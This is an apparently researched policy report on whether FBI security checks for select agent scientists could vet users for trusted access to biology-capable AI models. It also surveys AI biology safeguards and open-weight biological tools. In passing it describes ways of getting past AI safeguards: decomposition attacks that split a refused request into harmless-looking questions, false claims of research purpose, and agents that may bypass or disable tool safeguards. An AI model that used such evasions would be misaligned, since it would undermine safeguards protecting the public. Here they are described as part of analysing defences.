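# FBI security checks on select agent scientists as a credential for access to biological AI

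## Why AI companies need to know who is asking about biology

Anyone in the United States who wants to work with the anthrax bacterium, the Ebola virus or another of the most dangerous listed pathogens and toxins must first pass an FBI records check, the security risk assessment. The check controls physical access to laboratory stocks, and AI companies now face a similar decision about access to their models. Their most capable models can help with work on dangerous pathogens, so the companies withhold some biology answers from the public, including scientists who develop vaccines and drugs. The companies would like to relax the restriction for people they have reason to trust, and an existing government check looks like a convenient place to start. Whether it would work depends on what the check establishes, how many people hold an approval, whether an outsider could confirm one, and whom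 the requirement would shut out.

### The dual-use problem

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer would ask this because a vaccine has to show those features to the immune system. Someone who wanted a virus to evade existing immunity would ask it too, because those are the features to change. Their questions would have the same wording and the same correct answer.

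This kind of knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve legitimate research or cause harm, and it is common in medicine. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it is meant to protect against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

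A filter that judges only the text of a request will therefore turn away some legitimate researchers and answer some people it ought to refuse. Attackers can deliberately exploit the second kind of mistake. When a model refuses to explain how to make a virus evade the immune system, an attacker can split the request into ordinary-looking questions, perhaps starting with the one about antibodies, and combine the answers. Wybitul calls this a decomposition attack.

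Asking users why they want the information does not help much, because they can easily make up a reason and the company sees only what they type. Researchers have got past filters by claiming that they needed the information for legitimate work, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed. A company needs information from outside the conversation that a stranger would find hard to forge.

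### Blocking, downgrading and allowing

A company can act on information about who is asking only if it runs the model itself. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers. Users send it requests over the internet, and the developer can inspect both the requests and the replies.

One option is to give everyone less detailed answers. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes this as OpenAI's default for the general public. On dual-use subjects such as virology experiments and genetic engineering, the company trains its models to explain at a high level and to withhold step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory troubleshooting. Separate monitors scan for suspicious activity and block responses that appear unsafe, and human reviewers examine some cases.

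Anthropic instead passes flagged biology requests to a weaker model, Opus 5. Classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that detect restricted subject matter, check every request to its public Fable models. When a classifier flags a biology request, Opus 5 answers it and the user sees a notice of the switch. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including attached files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A harmless question can therefore be flagged because of an attached paper. Opus 5 has its own safeguards, and if they also flag the request, the user has to reword it.

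Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because its tests indicated that the model could give a malicious actor significant help. It expected the block to frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, and biology-related switches fell by about 85% in its testing. This mainly helped people with everyday health questions, students and clinicians. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the switch, and Anthropic still advises against using the Fable models, up to and including Fable 5.2, for professional biology research. A better classifier can tell a question about blood test results from one about viral proteins, but it cannot tell whether a vaccine designer or an attacker is asking about the proteins, because nothing in the text distinguishes them.

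OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, one user described leaving Codex, the company's coding agent, to work overnight on a research task before a deadline. The user said it stopped partway and displayed a notice that eligible researchers could apply for Trusted Access. This is a single complaint and doesn't show how often such interruptions happen.

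Both companies have responded by adopting the arrangement that the notice referred to, trusted access, which gives vetted users biology help that the company withholds from the public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas, and only vetted organisations get Mythos. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards intervene. The restriction therefore has little effect on science in general, but a large effect on the few fields it covers.

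A lighter rule for vetted users keeps customers happy and lets the company keep the public rule strict with less harm to research, because legitimate virologists have their own way in. The company also knows who its vetted users are. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on biological as well as nuclear threats, says in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) that managing access reduces the chance of misuse and gives the provider a basis for overseeing how people use the tool. To offer this kind of access, the company needs a way to decide who counts as vetted.

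### Select agents and the three parties to a credential

The US government already decides who may have access to dangerous physical materials in biology. Select agents and toxins are pathogens and toxins whose possession, use and transfer are regulated by law because they could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the health and agriculture departments, registers and inspects the laboratories that hold them and approves the people who may have access. The programme's *Security Risk Assessments* describes keeping these materials away from people who might intend to misuse them as a fundamental element of the rules. The FBI checks whether any of the restrictions in the USA PATRIOT Act apply to each person who requests access, and the programme uses the result to decide whether to authorise it.

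An AI company that accepted such an approval would be treating it as a portable credential, meaning proof of vetting that one body issues and others accept without doing the vetting themselves. A portable credential has an issuer, a holder and a party that relies on it. For example, a state issues a driving licence, the driver holds it, and a bartender relies on it to check the driver's age. This works because the licence records the one fact the bartender needs and has a photograph to compare with the customer's face. It doesn't help the bartender predict whether the customer will become violent.

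Here the issuer is the Federal Select Agent Program, acting on the FBI's search. The holder is the scientist, and the relying company is OpenAI, Anthropic or another developer. The program designed its check for a different decision, so it may not have looked into what the company wants to know. The scientist may have no document to show, or may not be free to show it. The company may be unable to confirm that an approval is genuine, belongs to the person presenting it and is still in force. An approval that can lapse or end early is worth much less to a company that isn't told when it does.

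### Five things a credential might show

"Trustworthy" bundles together several facts that have little to do with one another. For an AI company deciding whether to relax its biology safeguards, five matter:

- Identity: the person is who they claim to be, and is also the one using the account. Knowing this lets a company ban someone effectively or give investigators a name. On its own it keeps out only people who are unwilling to be identified.
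- Absence of a disqualifying record: somebody searched a defined set of records and found none of a defined set of problems. Such a search covers the past, and only the part of the past that left a record.
- Competence: the person has the training to do the work and to understand the answer. A doctorate or a biosafety certificate is evidence of this.
- Institutional oversight: an employer or a safety committee supervises the work, would have a chance of noticing misuse and has the power to stop it. Oversight belongs to a job, and a scientist who leaves the job leaves the oversight behind.
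- Legitimate purpose: the particular request serves a particular piece of defensible work. This is closest to what the company wants to know and the hardest to certify in advance, because purposes attach to projects and can change from one day to the next.

Proof of competence can make a user seem either safer or more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled people more efficient or mainly lets novices do what they otherwise could not. If novices are the worry, proof of training is reassuring, since a trained virologist could have worked out much of the answer unaided. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI could also help sophisticated actors design worse threats than they could alone. Training is part of the reason to worry about such people.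 A company should probably treat competence as a sign that someone has a real use for the answer, and look elsewhere for evidence of intent.

OpenAI's requirements for applicants suggest which information is hard for a company to collect. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation must supply verifiable identity and affiliation and a research purpose that fits its institutional mission. It also makes declarations about its internal controls, including "background checks where appropriate". So OpenAI gathers evidence on identity, oversight and purpose itself, and leaves any search of an individual's record to the employer. The FBI has already done that search for people with select agent approval, which is why relying on it has some appeal.

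### Models that no credential can gate

A credential is useful only if someone controls access to the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine, and no one can check who they are.

Much of the AI used in biology consists of specialised models rather than chatbots. These models are trained on protein or genetic data, and they predict how a sequence will behave or design a new one. Most come from universities, where publishing is the norm. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by the research group Epoch AI, catalogues 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, including a small number of general-purpose ones. About 58% come with open code for running them, 46% with their training data and 23% with open weights (these categories overlap). Only 3.8% are available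 solely through an API, a programming interface that lets the developer control who uses the model.

The 23% figure seems to conflict with the statement by Bengio and colleagues that most biological AI tools are open-weight. Part of the gap may come from Epoch AI's method. Its list includes many minor academic models, and for all but 72 entries a language model extracted the details from the published paper, which may not mention every release. Epoch AI's figure is more useful because it is based on an explicit count, but it probably understates what a determined person could obtain. Most of the models are small by current standards, and where the training code and data are public, a capable group could train its own copy.

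The most worrying tools are no better protected than the rest. RAND, a research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological tools and put 13 in the highest category of concern, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Several of the 13 can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity, a capability relevant to the antibody question. Bengio and colleagues report that 61.5% of the high-concern group, or eight of the 13, were fully open source.

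Safeguards built into AI models offer little protection. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 3.2% of the models it examined, and in only 1.4% when it excluded the leading general-purpose language models. Some developers remove dangerous viral sequences from the training data before releasing a model's weights, but users can restore the lost capability by training the model further on those sequences. Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that many of the tools and data from drug and biotechnology companies are proprietary and so already restricted, and that open-source tools, including those from academia, concern her more. Open availability is also a problem with general-purpose models. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity group SecureBio found the strongest guardrails in a handful of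 closed models, but cautioned that these offer little practical security if people can download highly capable models with looser rules.

Vetting the users of hosted models can still be useful when biological tools are downloadable, because many of these tools take biological knowledge and programming skill to run. The user has to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, interpret its outputs and often connect several tools together. The Frontier Model Forum argues that general-purpose AI can take over much of this work, and so can widen access to biological capabilities without advancing the science. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) provides early evidence for this claim, reporting that AI agents could already carry out initial interactions with such tools. The Forum also points to experiments suggesting that agents may bypass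 or disable safeguards inside an individual tool, which makes control over the agent more important. A company that hosts the agent has that control, but it will matter less if agents that anyone can download become as good at this work.

An interviewee for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) observed that more companies are selling access to specialised biological design tools through web interfaces and APIs, which lets customers use a model while its weights stay private. Those companies could also ask customers for a credential.

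## What the FBI security risk assessment checks

The FBI's security risk assessment checks only whether a person falls into any of the categories of people Congress decided to keep away from select agents. Analysts search databases, but they don't interview the applicant or review the research. An AI company that relied on the result would need to know which categories Congress chose and which records the analysts search.

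### Where the check came from

Congress created the check in two steps. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime for a "restricted person" to possess, ship or receive a select agent. It defined restricted persons by a list of criteria, including serious criminal convictions and unlawful presence in the country, and Congress extended the list in 2004. A restricted person who knowingly breaks the ban faces up to ten years in prison. But the act included no procedure for identifying laboratory workers who met the criteria.

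Congress required this check in the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which the president signed in June 2002, after anthrax sent through the mail had killed five people. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the attorney general to search criminal, immigration, national security and other government databases for the "sole purpose" of identifying people in the categories listed in the law. The health or agriculture department then decides on access. Congress also made it a crime that year to possess select agents without registration, according to a later U.S. House of Representatives report on the law's history.

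The attorney general assigned security risk assessments to the FBI in January 2003, according to the FBI's *Supporting Statement* for the application form. By April the FBI had set up its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group in Clarksburg, West Virginia. Fewer than half of laboratories had previously run background checks on staff with access to select agents, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). About 80% of laboratories at research institutes and companies had done so, compared with fewer than 20% of state and university laboratories.

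### From request to decision

A person can undergo the check only if a registered entity, meaning a laboratory, university, company or agency approved to hold select agents, puts them forward as having a legitimate need for access.

Suppose a university hires a virologist to study Rift Valley fever virus, which is on the select agent list. The university's Responsible Official, who answers to the Federal Select Agent Program for compliance, submits a request through the programme's online system, which generates a unique identifying number for the virologist. The number belongs to the virologist rather than the university, according to the programme's *FAQ*, and lets the FBI and the programme match their records.

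The virologist then fills in form FD-961. The version issued by the FBI (2023) collects names and aliases, a Social Security number, email addresses, every state of residence since the age of 18 and a recent photograph. It also has nine questions about the criteria for restricted persons, which the applicant answers "yes", "no" or "unsure". Anyone who answers "yes" or "unsure" must attach an explanation and supporting documents, such as court papers. Lying on the form is a felony that carries up to five years in prison.

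By signing, the virologist also lets the Justice Department collect financial, medical and intelligence information from any relevant source, including other people. This permission is much wider than the routine search. The FBI estimates that the application takes about an hour and a half and costs the applicant $15.44, mostly for the photograph.

The Responsible Official confirms that the form is complete and signs it. A local law enforcement agency takes the virologist's fingerprints on two cards, and the form and cards go to Clarksburg by post. An analyst there searches the databases and determines whether the virologist is a restricted person. The FBI reports the result to whichever department oversees the university under the programme, health or agriculture, and programme officials there grant or deny access.

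The virologist has no access to select agents in the meantime, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual*. The university can ask for a faster decision if it has a good reason, such as a public health emergency or a short visit by a prominent researcher.

An approval lasts for up to three years. Until June 2011 it lasted for five, but the programme shortened the period after a federal working group on laboratory security recommended more frequent checks. To renew, the virologist sends a new FD-961 during the last 90 days of the approval and usually doesn't need new fingerprints. The programme can cancel an approval early if it receives relevant new information, and the university can end the virologist's access whenever the virologist no longer needs it.

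Someone the programme turns down has 180 days to appeal in writing and must give a factual basis. The person remains restricted during the appeal.

### Nine automatic bars

The U.S. Code lists nine grounds for treating someone as a restricted person. The instructions that the FBI supplies with form FD-961 explain how it interprets most of them:

- **Indictment:** the person is under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. A formal accusation by a prosecutor without a grand jury also counts.
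- **Conviction:** any court, including a foreign one, has convicted the person of such a crime. The maximum possible sentence is what matters, so a person who received only probation can still be restricted. Convictions that a court has expunged or set aside do not count, and neither do those for which the person has received a pardon.
- **Flight from justice:** the person has fled a state to avoid prosecution or to avoid giving testimony in a criminal case.
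- **Drug use:** the person is an unlawful user of a controlled substance. Evidence can include a drug conviction or a failed drug test within the past year.
- **Immigration status:** the person is in the United States unlawfully, for example after overstaying a visa or breaking its terms.
- **Mental health:** a court or other authority has committed the person to a mental institution or has "adjudicated" them "a mental defective". The FBI applies that outdated legal phrase to people whom an authority has found dangerous, or unable to manage their own affairs, because of mental illness or very low intelligence. Voluntary admission to hospital does not count.
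- **Links to a state sponsor of terrorism:** the person is a national of a country that the State Department has designated as one, such as North Korea, and is not a permanent US resident. People of any nationality who act for such a government are restricted too.
- **Military discharge:** the person received a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces. A bad conduct discharge, which is less severe, does not count.
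- **Terrorist organisation:** the person belongs to one, acts for one or is under its direction or control.

Each of the nine criteria automatically bars access. The programme has to deny or revoke approval even for someone it considers careful and trustworthy. It cannot take into account that a conviction is 30 years old or non-violent. The question about commitment to a mental institution covers the applicant's whole life.

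Some of the grounds for restriction apply to people who may not realise it. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), a set of slides for laboratories, warns that marijuana use within the past year can still lead to restriction in states where it is legal, because federal law prohibits it. The slides also explain that foreign scientists need a valid immigration status, such as a visa or permanent residence. A federal work permit is not enough, because it gives someone the right to work but not an immigration status.

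Restricted status limits physical access to select agents but does little to limit access to knowledge about them. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Acceptable Conditions for Allowing a “Restricted Person” Access* (2017) even allows a laboratory to let a restricted person into a room where it keeps select agents, as long as the laboratory secures the agents first and an approved colleague escorts the visitor continuously. An AI company would be using the nine criteria to control access to information, although Congress chose them to decide who may handle pathogens.

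### Where officials have discretion

Three further categories depend on suspicion, and nobody has to have charged the person with anything. They cover anyone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of:

- committing a federal crime of terrorism;
- knowing involvement with an organisation that engages in terrorism or in intentional crimes of violence;
- being an agent of a foreign power.

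For these categories, the U.S. Code leaves the decision to the health secretary, who consults the attorney general and limits or denies access if that seems appropriate. The Federal Select Agent Program likewise states that it "may deny, limit, or revoke" approval in such cases, although the 2005 review by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General treated them as automatic bars. The programme can also deny, limit or revoke approval whenever it finds this necessary to protect human, animal or plant health.

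These categories are the most relevant to an AI company because they concern possible hostile intent and can cover people with no criminal record. They are also the hardest for a company to check on its own, since the evidence may be classified. But they can only apply to someone who has already attracted an agency's attention.

### Which records the FBI searches

The FBI's 2024 slides contain its fullest published list of the sources it checks. Some searches use the applicant's fingerprints, and others use details such as name and date of birth.

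| Kind of record | Sources the FBI names |
|---|---|
| Criminal history | FBI fingerprint records, state and federal criminal records, court files and websites, Canadian police and court records |
| Warrants and terrorism | National Crime Information Center (including the no-fly list), Department of Homeland Security records |
| Current investigations | Classified FBI databases |
| Immigration | Department of Homeland Security records |
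| Military | Department of Defense fingerprint records |
| Mental health | Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense records |
| Other | Reports of police incidents, a file on people refused firearms, and Accurint, a database of biographical and criminal information |

The FBI checks much more than criminal records. Its search of classified databases, for instance, can reveal a federal investigation that the applicant does not know about.

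Canada is the only foreign country whose police and court records appear on the list. A conviction in France or India would count under the law, but the FBI might not find it unless the applicant disclosed it or another US agency had recorded it. The check is therefore likely to reveal less about a scientist who recently moved to the United States than about one who grew up there.

Mental health records have a similar gap. The only medical sources on the list are the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense. A civilian's commitment to a psychiatric hospital might show up in police or firearms records, but otherwise the FBI depends on the applicant to disclose it. Drug use is even harder to detect because applicants take no drug test. A drug user who has never tested positive or had trouble with the police could probably pass by lying.

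The FBI also watches for some changes between renewals. It keeps applicants' fingerprints on file and uses a service called Rap Back, which sends an alert when police arrest an applicant. Agencies using the service can also choose to receive notices of court outcomes, warrants, entries on the sex offender register and deaths. The FBI does not specify which of these optional notices its bioterrorism analysts receive. The FBI automatically enrols all foreign-born applicants in a second service, which alerts the analysts when fingerprints later submitted to the Department of Homeland Security's system match an applicant's.

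According to the privacy notice on form FD-961, the FBI will use applicants' information to search its databases for as long as they remain in the programme, but the notice gives no schedule for these searches. Alerts based on fingerprints work well for arrests inside the United States. They are less likely to reveal an arrest abroad, a new drug habit or a commitment to hospital, any of which could go unnoticed until the next renewal or later.

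### How many people fail

Very few applicants fail. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals, and the FBI identified 18 people as restricted. Their reasons were:

| Reason for restriction in 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| Unlawful presence in the United States | 7 |
| Conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 6 |
| Unlawful drug use | 3 |
| Mental health adjudication | 1 |
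| Indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 1 |

The 4,210 approvals and 18 restrictions total 4,228 outcomes, which gives a refusal rate of about 0.4%. This rate is approximate because the programme counts a separate approval for each laboratory where a person has access, and a scientist who works at two can be counted twice. The effect is probably small, since at the end of 2024 there were only about 4% more approvals in force than people holding them. A correction of that size would still leave the rate at about 0.4%.

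Renewals matter more for interpreting the figure, because people who are renewing have passed before and so are less likely to fail than newcomers. In the 2013 fiscal year, about 51% of applicants were renewing, according to the FBI. If the share was the same in 2024 and all 18 restricted people were new applicants, about 0.9% of newcomers failed. This is only a rough illustration, because the published figures don't separate the two groups.

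The results for 2024 were typical. The FBI restricted between 10 and 30 people a year from 2015 to 2023. By July 2024 it had completed 88,536 assessments since the programme began and restricted 500 people, a rate of just under 0.6%. The annual report for 2024 appears to be the latest. In June 2026 the Federal Select Agent Program (2026) published a summary of its work in 2025, which covers how quickly it issued inspection reports but not who passed the FBI check.

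Some of the restrictions may have arisen only because scientists applied too early. A foreign scientist has to be in the United States before applying. According to the FBI's instructions, if the form arrives before the scientist does, the FBI will find no record of legal entry and class the applicant as unlawfully present. The annual report doesn't show how many of the seven immigration cases came about this way, but an AI company could learn nothing about a person's intentions from such a mistake.

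None of the 18 people was restricted for links to terrorism or to a state that sponsors it. The check may still have found such links in other people. The table covers people who met one of the nine automatic criteria, so it may leave out anyone the programme turned away on suspicion alone.

A low refusal rate is also hard to interpret because most unsuitable people probably never apply. The criteria are public and listed on the form, so a person with a serious conviction has little reason to fill it in, and a laboratory has little reason to sponsor someone it expects to fail. The rate would be low whether the check deterred many dangerous people or hardly any had ever wanted access.

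Appeals rarely change the outcome. Four people appealed in 2024 and none succeeded. This is expected, because the criteria are automatic and an appeal can succeed only by correcting a mistaken record.

### The inspector general's early review

The Justice Department's inspector general examined the programme in 2004 and early 2005, after hearing that the FBI had a backlog of applications. The inspectors traced the backlog to a rushed start. Laboratories were supposed to submit all applications by April 2003, but only 11% of the eventual total arrived on time. About 41% had missing or unusable information. In October the FBI replaced 18 experienced temporary staff with a permanent team of nine, which cut its capacity from about 1,200 checks a month to 500.

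By November 2003, when everyone who needed access was supposed to have been checked, 3,855 applications were still waiting. The health and agriculture departments gave provisional access to people who had sent in complete applications, so important laboratories could keep working. The FBI reduced the queue to 401 by June 2004 and was then routinely finishing applications within 45 days. Longer delays usually came from old court files that analysts had to obtain on paper, or from hospitals reluctant to share mental health records.

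The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that the FBI was managing the programme effectively, judging it on speed and administration. The inspectors did not examine whether the right people were being kept out, on the grounds that access decisions belonged to the other two departments.

By the end of 2004 the FBI had completed 12,982 assessments and restricted 72 people. Another 1,080 applications were withdrawn, 15 times the number of restrictions. Some applicants had presumably changed jobs or no longer needed access, while others may have expected to fail. The 2024 report doesn't give the number of withdrawals, so the recent refusal rate could leave out a larger group of people who withdrew.

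Convictions were the reason for most of the early restrictions (53 cases), but for only six of 18 in 2024. This may be because the first round tested people who were already in their jobs, while laboratories today know the rules before they hire. Appeals also succeeded more often in the early years. The FBI reversed its decision in six of the first 20 appeals, and applicants with old convictions could win by persuading a state or local government to expunge the record.

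The inspectors also compared the check with the investigations behind a top secret clearance and a moderate-risk government job. FBI analysts searched several databases that those investigations did not routinely cover, including the FBI's own classified files and a terrorist tracking database. But unlike the other investigators, they did not interview the applicant, contact references, obtain a credit report, or verify education, employment or places of residence.

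The Department of Defense argued that the check was redundant for people with security clearances and asked for an exemption for 400 of its staff and contractors. An interagency group refused because the 2002 act did not allow one. So within the US government, one department's vetting could not replace another's, even when the first was more thorough in some respects.

### How the check measures up

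The check is strong on two of the five things a credential might show. One is identity, at least for the FBI's purposes. An applicant supplies fingerprints, a photograph and a Social Security number, and an official at the laboratory signs the form. Someone using a false name would have to deceive both the employer and the FBI. However, the check doesn't link the applicant to a particular AI account, so the AI company would have to do that itself.

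The check also provides good evidence that a person has no disqualifying record in the United States. An AI company could not search classified databases or records of ongoing federal investigations, and few employers could. The evidence is weaker for people who have spent most of their lives abroad and for problems such as drug use that often leave no record.

The security risk assessment offers no evidence of competence. The CDC, the health department agency that helps run the select agent programme, requires it for everyone who will have access to select agents, as well as for Responsible Officials and some of the people who own or control a laboratory. Applicants include janitorial, maintenance, IT and shipping staff. A janitor goes through the same search as a virologist, and neither has to show an understanding of virology. A company could also ask for a person's job title or publications,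 but it would then be relying on those, rather than the FBI check, to judge competence.

Passing the assessment suggests some institutional oversight, because the person must have had a sponsor. The programme also inspects registered laboratories, and carried out 196 inspections in 2024. But the FBI's search does not cover how well a laboratory supervises its staff. The oversight also concerns select agents. Inspectors would have no particular reason to see what a scientist had asked an AI model from a personal account at home.

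The check reveals very little about purpose or intent. Unless an agency already has suspicions, analysts have no information about what an applicant plans to do, and someone who forms a harmful plan after passing will look the same in the databases until an incident creates a record. The programme reviews the purpose of laboratory work separately from the individual's check, by requiring each laboratory to describe its research in its registration and get approval for changes. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program approved 126 new work objectives, 111 for laboratories overseen by the health department and 15 for those overseen by the agriculture department, along with 551 changes to existing objectives. Those descriptions would be more useful than the FBI result to an AI company judging whether a request made sense.

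## Whether an AI company could verify an approval

A scientist who has passed the FBI check may have no proof of it. The government reports the result to the laboratory, keeps its database closed to outsiders and shares a person's approval only with other registered laboratories. An AI company could get confirmation if the scientist and the laboratory cooperated, but it might not find out when the approval ended.

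### What an approved scientist can show

Under the U.S. Code, the health department must tell the laboratory whether it has granted or denied access. It has to tell the scientist only if it denies access. The laboratory's Responsible Official sees an approval as a change of status in eFSAP, the online system that laboratories use to deal with the Federal Select Agent Program. In about 2012 the programme still sent results by letter, but those letters too went to the Responsible Official.

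Each scientist has a unique identifying number, but it is weak evidence of approval. Scientists receive the number before the FBI searches any records, so those who later fail the check have one too, and those who pass keep it after their approval ends. Every laboratory that adds a scientist to its registration needs the number, so it is not secret. The programme's guidance on approvals describes no card, public register or query service that would let an outsider check it.

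A scientist could get something more official by requesting their own file. CDC's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2020), a public notice covering the health department's records in eFSAP, requires the scientist to write to the CDC and either have the signature notarised or certify their identity. A request under false pretences carries a fine of up to $5,000. The scientist could forward the reply to an AI company, but the company would be getting it from the person with the most reason to alter it, and the reply would show only the scientist's status on the day the CDC answered.

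### Approvals at more than one laboratory

One current security risk assessment can already support access at several laboratories, which is why the Federal Select Agent Program counted 9,225 access approvals at the end of 2024 but only 8,902 approved people. The 323 extra approvals belonged to people such as collaborators and guest researchers. At most 3.6% of approved people had access at more than one laboratory, and the share is lower if some had access at three or more.

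The process is set out in the programme's FAQ and in eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, the online text of the federal regulation. Suppose the virologist who studies Rift Valley fever virus at a university wants to spend three months at a registered government laboratory:

1. The virologist asks the university's Responsible Official to have the programme share the approval with the government laboratory for a set period.
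2. The government laboratory contacts the university and gets the virologist's identifying number from the university or the programme.
3. The government laboratory's Responsible Official adds the virologist and the number to its registration in eFSAP and informs its contact at the programme.
4. Once the programme approves the addition, the virologist can start work without a new form, fingerprints or FBI search.
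5. If the university ends the virologist's access during the visit, its Responsible Official must immediately tell both the programme and the government laboratory.

Under the programme's earlier, stricter rules, from about 2012, a scientist who moved to another registered laboratory needed a full new assessment and received a new identifying number. For a visit, the home laboratory wrote a letter confirming that its registration listed the scientist. The letter gave the scientist's full name, date of birth, identifying number and date of approval. An AI company could ask for a letter with the same information.

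The visitor process works because the same regulator oversees both laboratories. Each has a Responsible Official with legal duties and an eFSAP account, and inspectors visit both. The regulation allows the programme to share a person's status only with "another registered individual or entity". To register, an AI company would have to apply to hold select agents, describe the laboratory where it planned to keep them and allow inspections.

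### When an approval ends

An approval depends on the scientist's job. When the virologist leaves the university or stops needing select agents there, the Responsible Official must immediately notify the Federal Select Agent Program and give the reason. Access ends as soon as the programme receives the notice. If the virologist later joins another registered laboratory, the FBI must do a new check, with new fingerprints. The programme's FAQ says a person can "possibly" move without a new check, but this probably works only for someone who still has an approval somewhere, for example because the new laboratory added them before the old one removed them.

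Laboratories also leave the programme, and 105 gave up their registrations between 2015 and 2024, including three in 2024. A laboratory that withdraws has to prove that it has destroyed its select agents or transferred them to another registered laboratory. Its staff presumably lose their approvals there, since they have nothing left to access, but anyone also approved at a second laboratory could keep working at that one.

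Most of these endings would give an AI company no reason to distrust the person. A scientist who retires or takes a job in a different field is no more dangerous than before. A suspension is more worrying, and the company could easily miss it. A laboratory can suspend someone's access, perhaps while it looks into a complaint, without telling the programme, because the rules require notice only when it terminates access. The government's database would then still show a valid approval even though the scientist's employer had doubts.

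### What the law allows

A laboratory can sponsor someone for the check only if that person needs access to select agents, and wanting help from an AI model does not count as a need. A laboratory that submitted names on that basis could face a civil penalty of up to $500,000. Someone without an employer can register as an individual, but then takes on the duties of a laboratory, including having a security plan and a biosafety plan and undergoing inspections. A computational biologist who works entirely on a laptop has no way to apply.

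Two sets of rules limit what the government can disclose about people who already have approval. The first, in select agent law, bars federal agencies from releasing certain records under the Freedom of Information Act. These include the national database and anything that reveals which laboratories have registered or what they hold. The agriculture department's version, reproduced in the National Select Agent Registry's *Freedom Of Information Act*, protects the identity of "a specific person", while the health department's version says "a specific registered person". The agriculture version may therefore protect individual scientists more. Neither version stops a scientist or a university from telling an AI company about an approval, although the university's own security policy might.

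The other constraint is the Privacy Act, which generally prevents an agency from disclosing a person's records without written consent. An agency can publish exceptions, called routine uses, and the CDC lists 12 for its eFSAP records. These allow disclosure to recipients such as the agriculture department, contractors, courts and law enforcement. One lets the CDC help another federal or state agency judge whether someone is trustworthy, but only for access to select agents. No routine use covers confirming an approval to a company vetting its customers.

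If the scientist consented in writing, the Privacy Act would let the CDC tell an AI company whether the scientist is approved, but nothing would require it to. The consent that applicants already sign on the FBI form probably isn't enough. It mostly covers disclosure to government bodies and to people whose help the Justice Department needs in assessing the applicant. A final clause also permits disclosure in support of "national security efforts to protect public health and safety more generally". The government could perhaps read that clause broadly enough to cover AI access, but a company could not require it to.

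Whether the law would have to change depends on what the company wants:

- **A letter from the laboratory** appears to need no change, because the government discloses nothing.
- **Confirmation from the government** would probably need a new regulation, since the current one provides for sharing a person's status only with registered laboratories. The agriculture department has its own regulations and records, so it would have to make matching changes.
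- **Confirmation without the scientist's consent** would also need a new routine use. When the CDC added five in 2020, it gave the public 30 days to comment and notified Congress and the White House budget office in advance. The Privacy Act requires a routine use to be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the records. The CDC collects these to track select agents and prevent threats to public health, so critics could argue that AI access is too far removed.
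- **New FBI checks on people who don't handle select agents** would need an act of Congress. The current law authorises searches only on names that laboratories submit, and only to find people in the categories it lists.

The programme has shared its data for other security purposes. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agent (SA) Grams* (2012), a collection of notices to laboratories, it agreed in 2008 to give the Department of Homeland Security each registered laboratory's name, location and agents, so that the department could help laboratories find weaknesses in their security. This is only a partial precedent, because the data concerned laboratories rather than individual scientists and stayed within the federal government.

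### Three ways to confirm an approval

A letter from the Responsible Official is the only one of the three routes an AI company could use now. The letter could confirm that the scientist has a current approval and state when it expires. If the laboratory was willing, the letter could also describe the scientist's job and research. The number of laboratories is manageable. There were 230 at the end of 2024, with an average of about 40 approvals each.

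The company would have trouble confirming that a letter was genuine. It could telephone a well-known university, but a small biotechnology firm would be harder to check because the government doesn't publish a list of registered laboratories. The Responsible Official also works for an organisation that may benefit from the access. To find out about withdrawn approvals, the company would need a contract requiring the laboratory to report them, similar to what laboratories must already do for each other when a scientist is visiting. The contract could also cover suspensions, which only the laboratory is certain to know about.

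With a government query service, the company would submit the scientist's name, date of birth and identifying number, and the programme would answer yes or no. The scientist could not forge the answer, and it would be up to date because eFSAP already records who has access and laboratories enter changes directly. The company could repeat the query every day or ask for an alert when the answer changed. The query would still miss suspensions, and the company could not tell from a "no" whether the person had failed the check, left a job or never applied.

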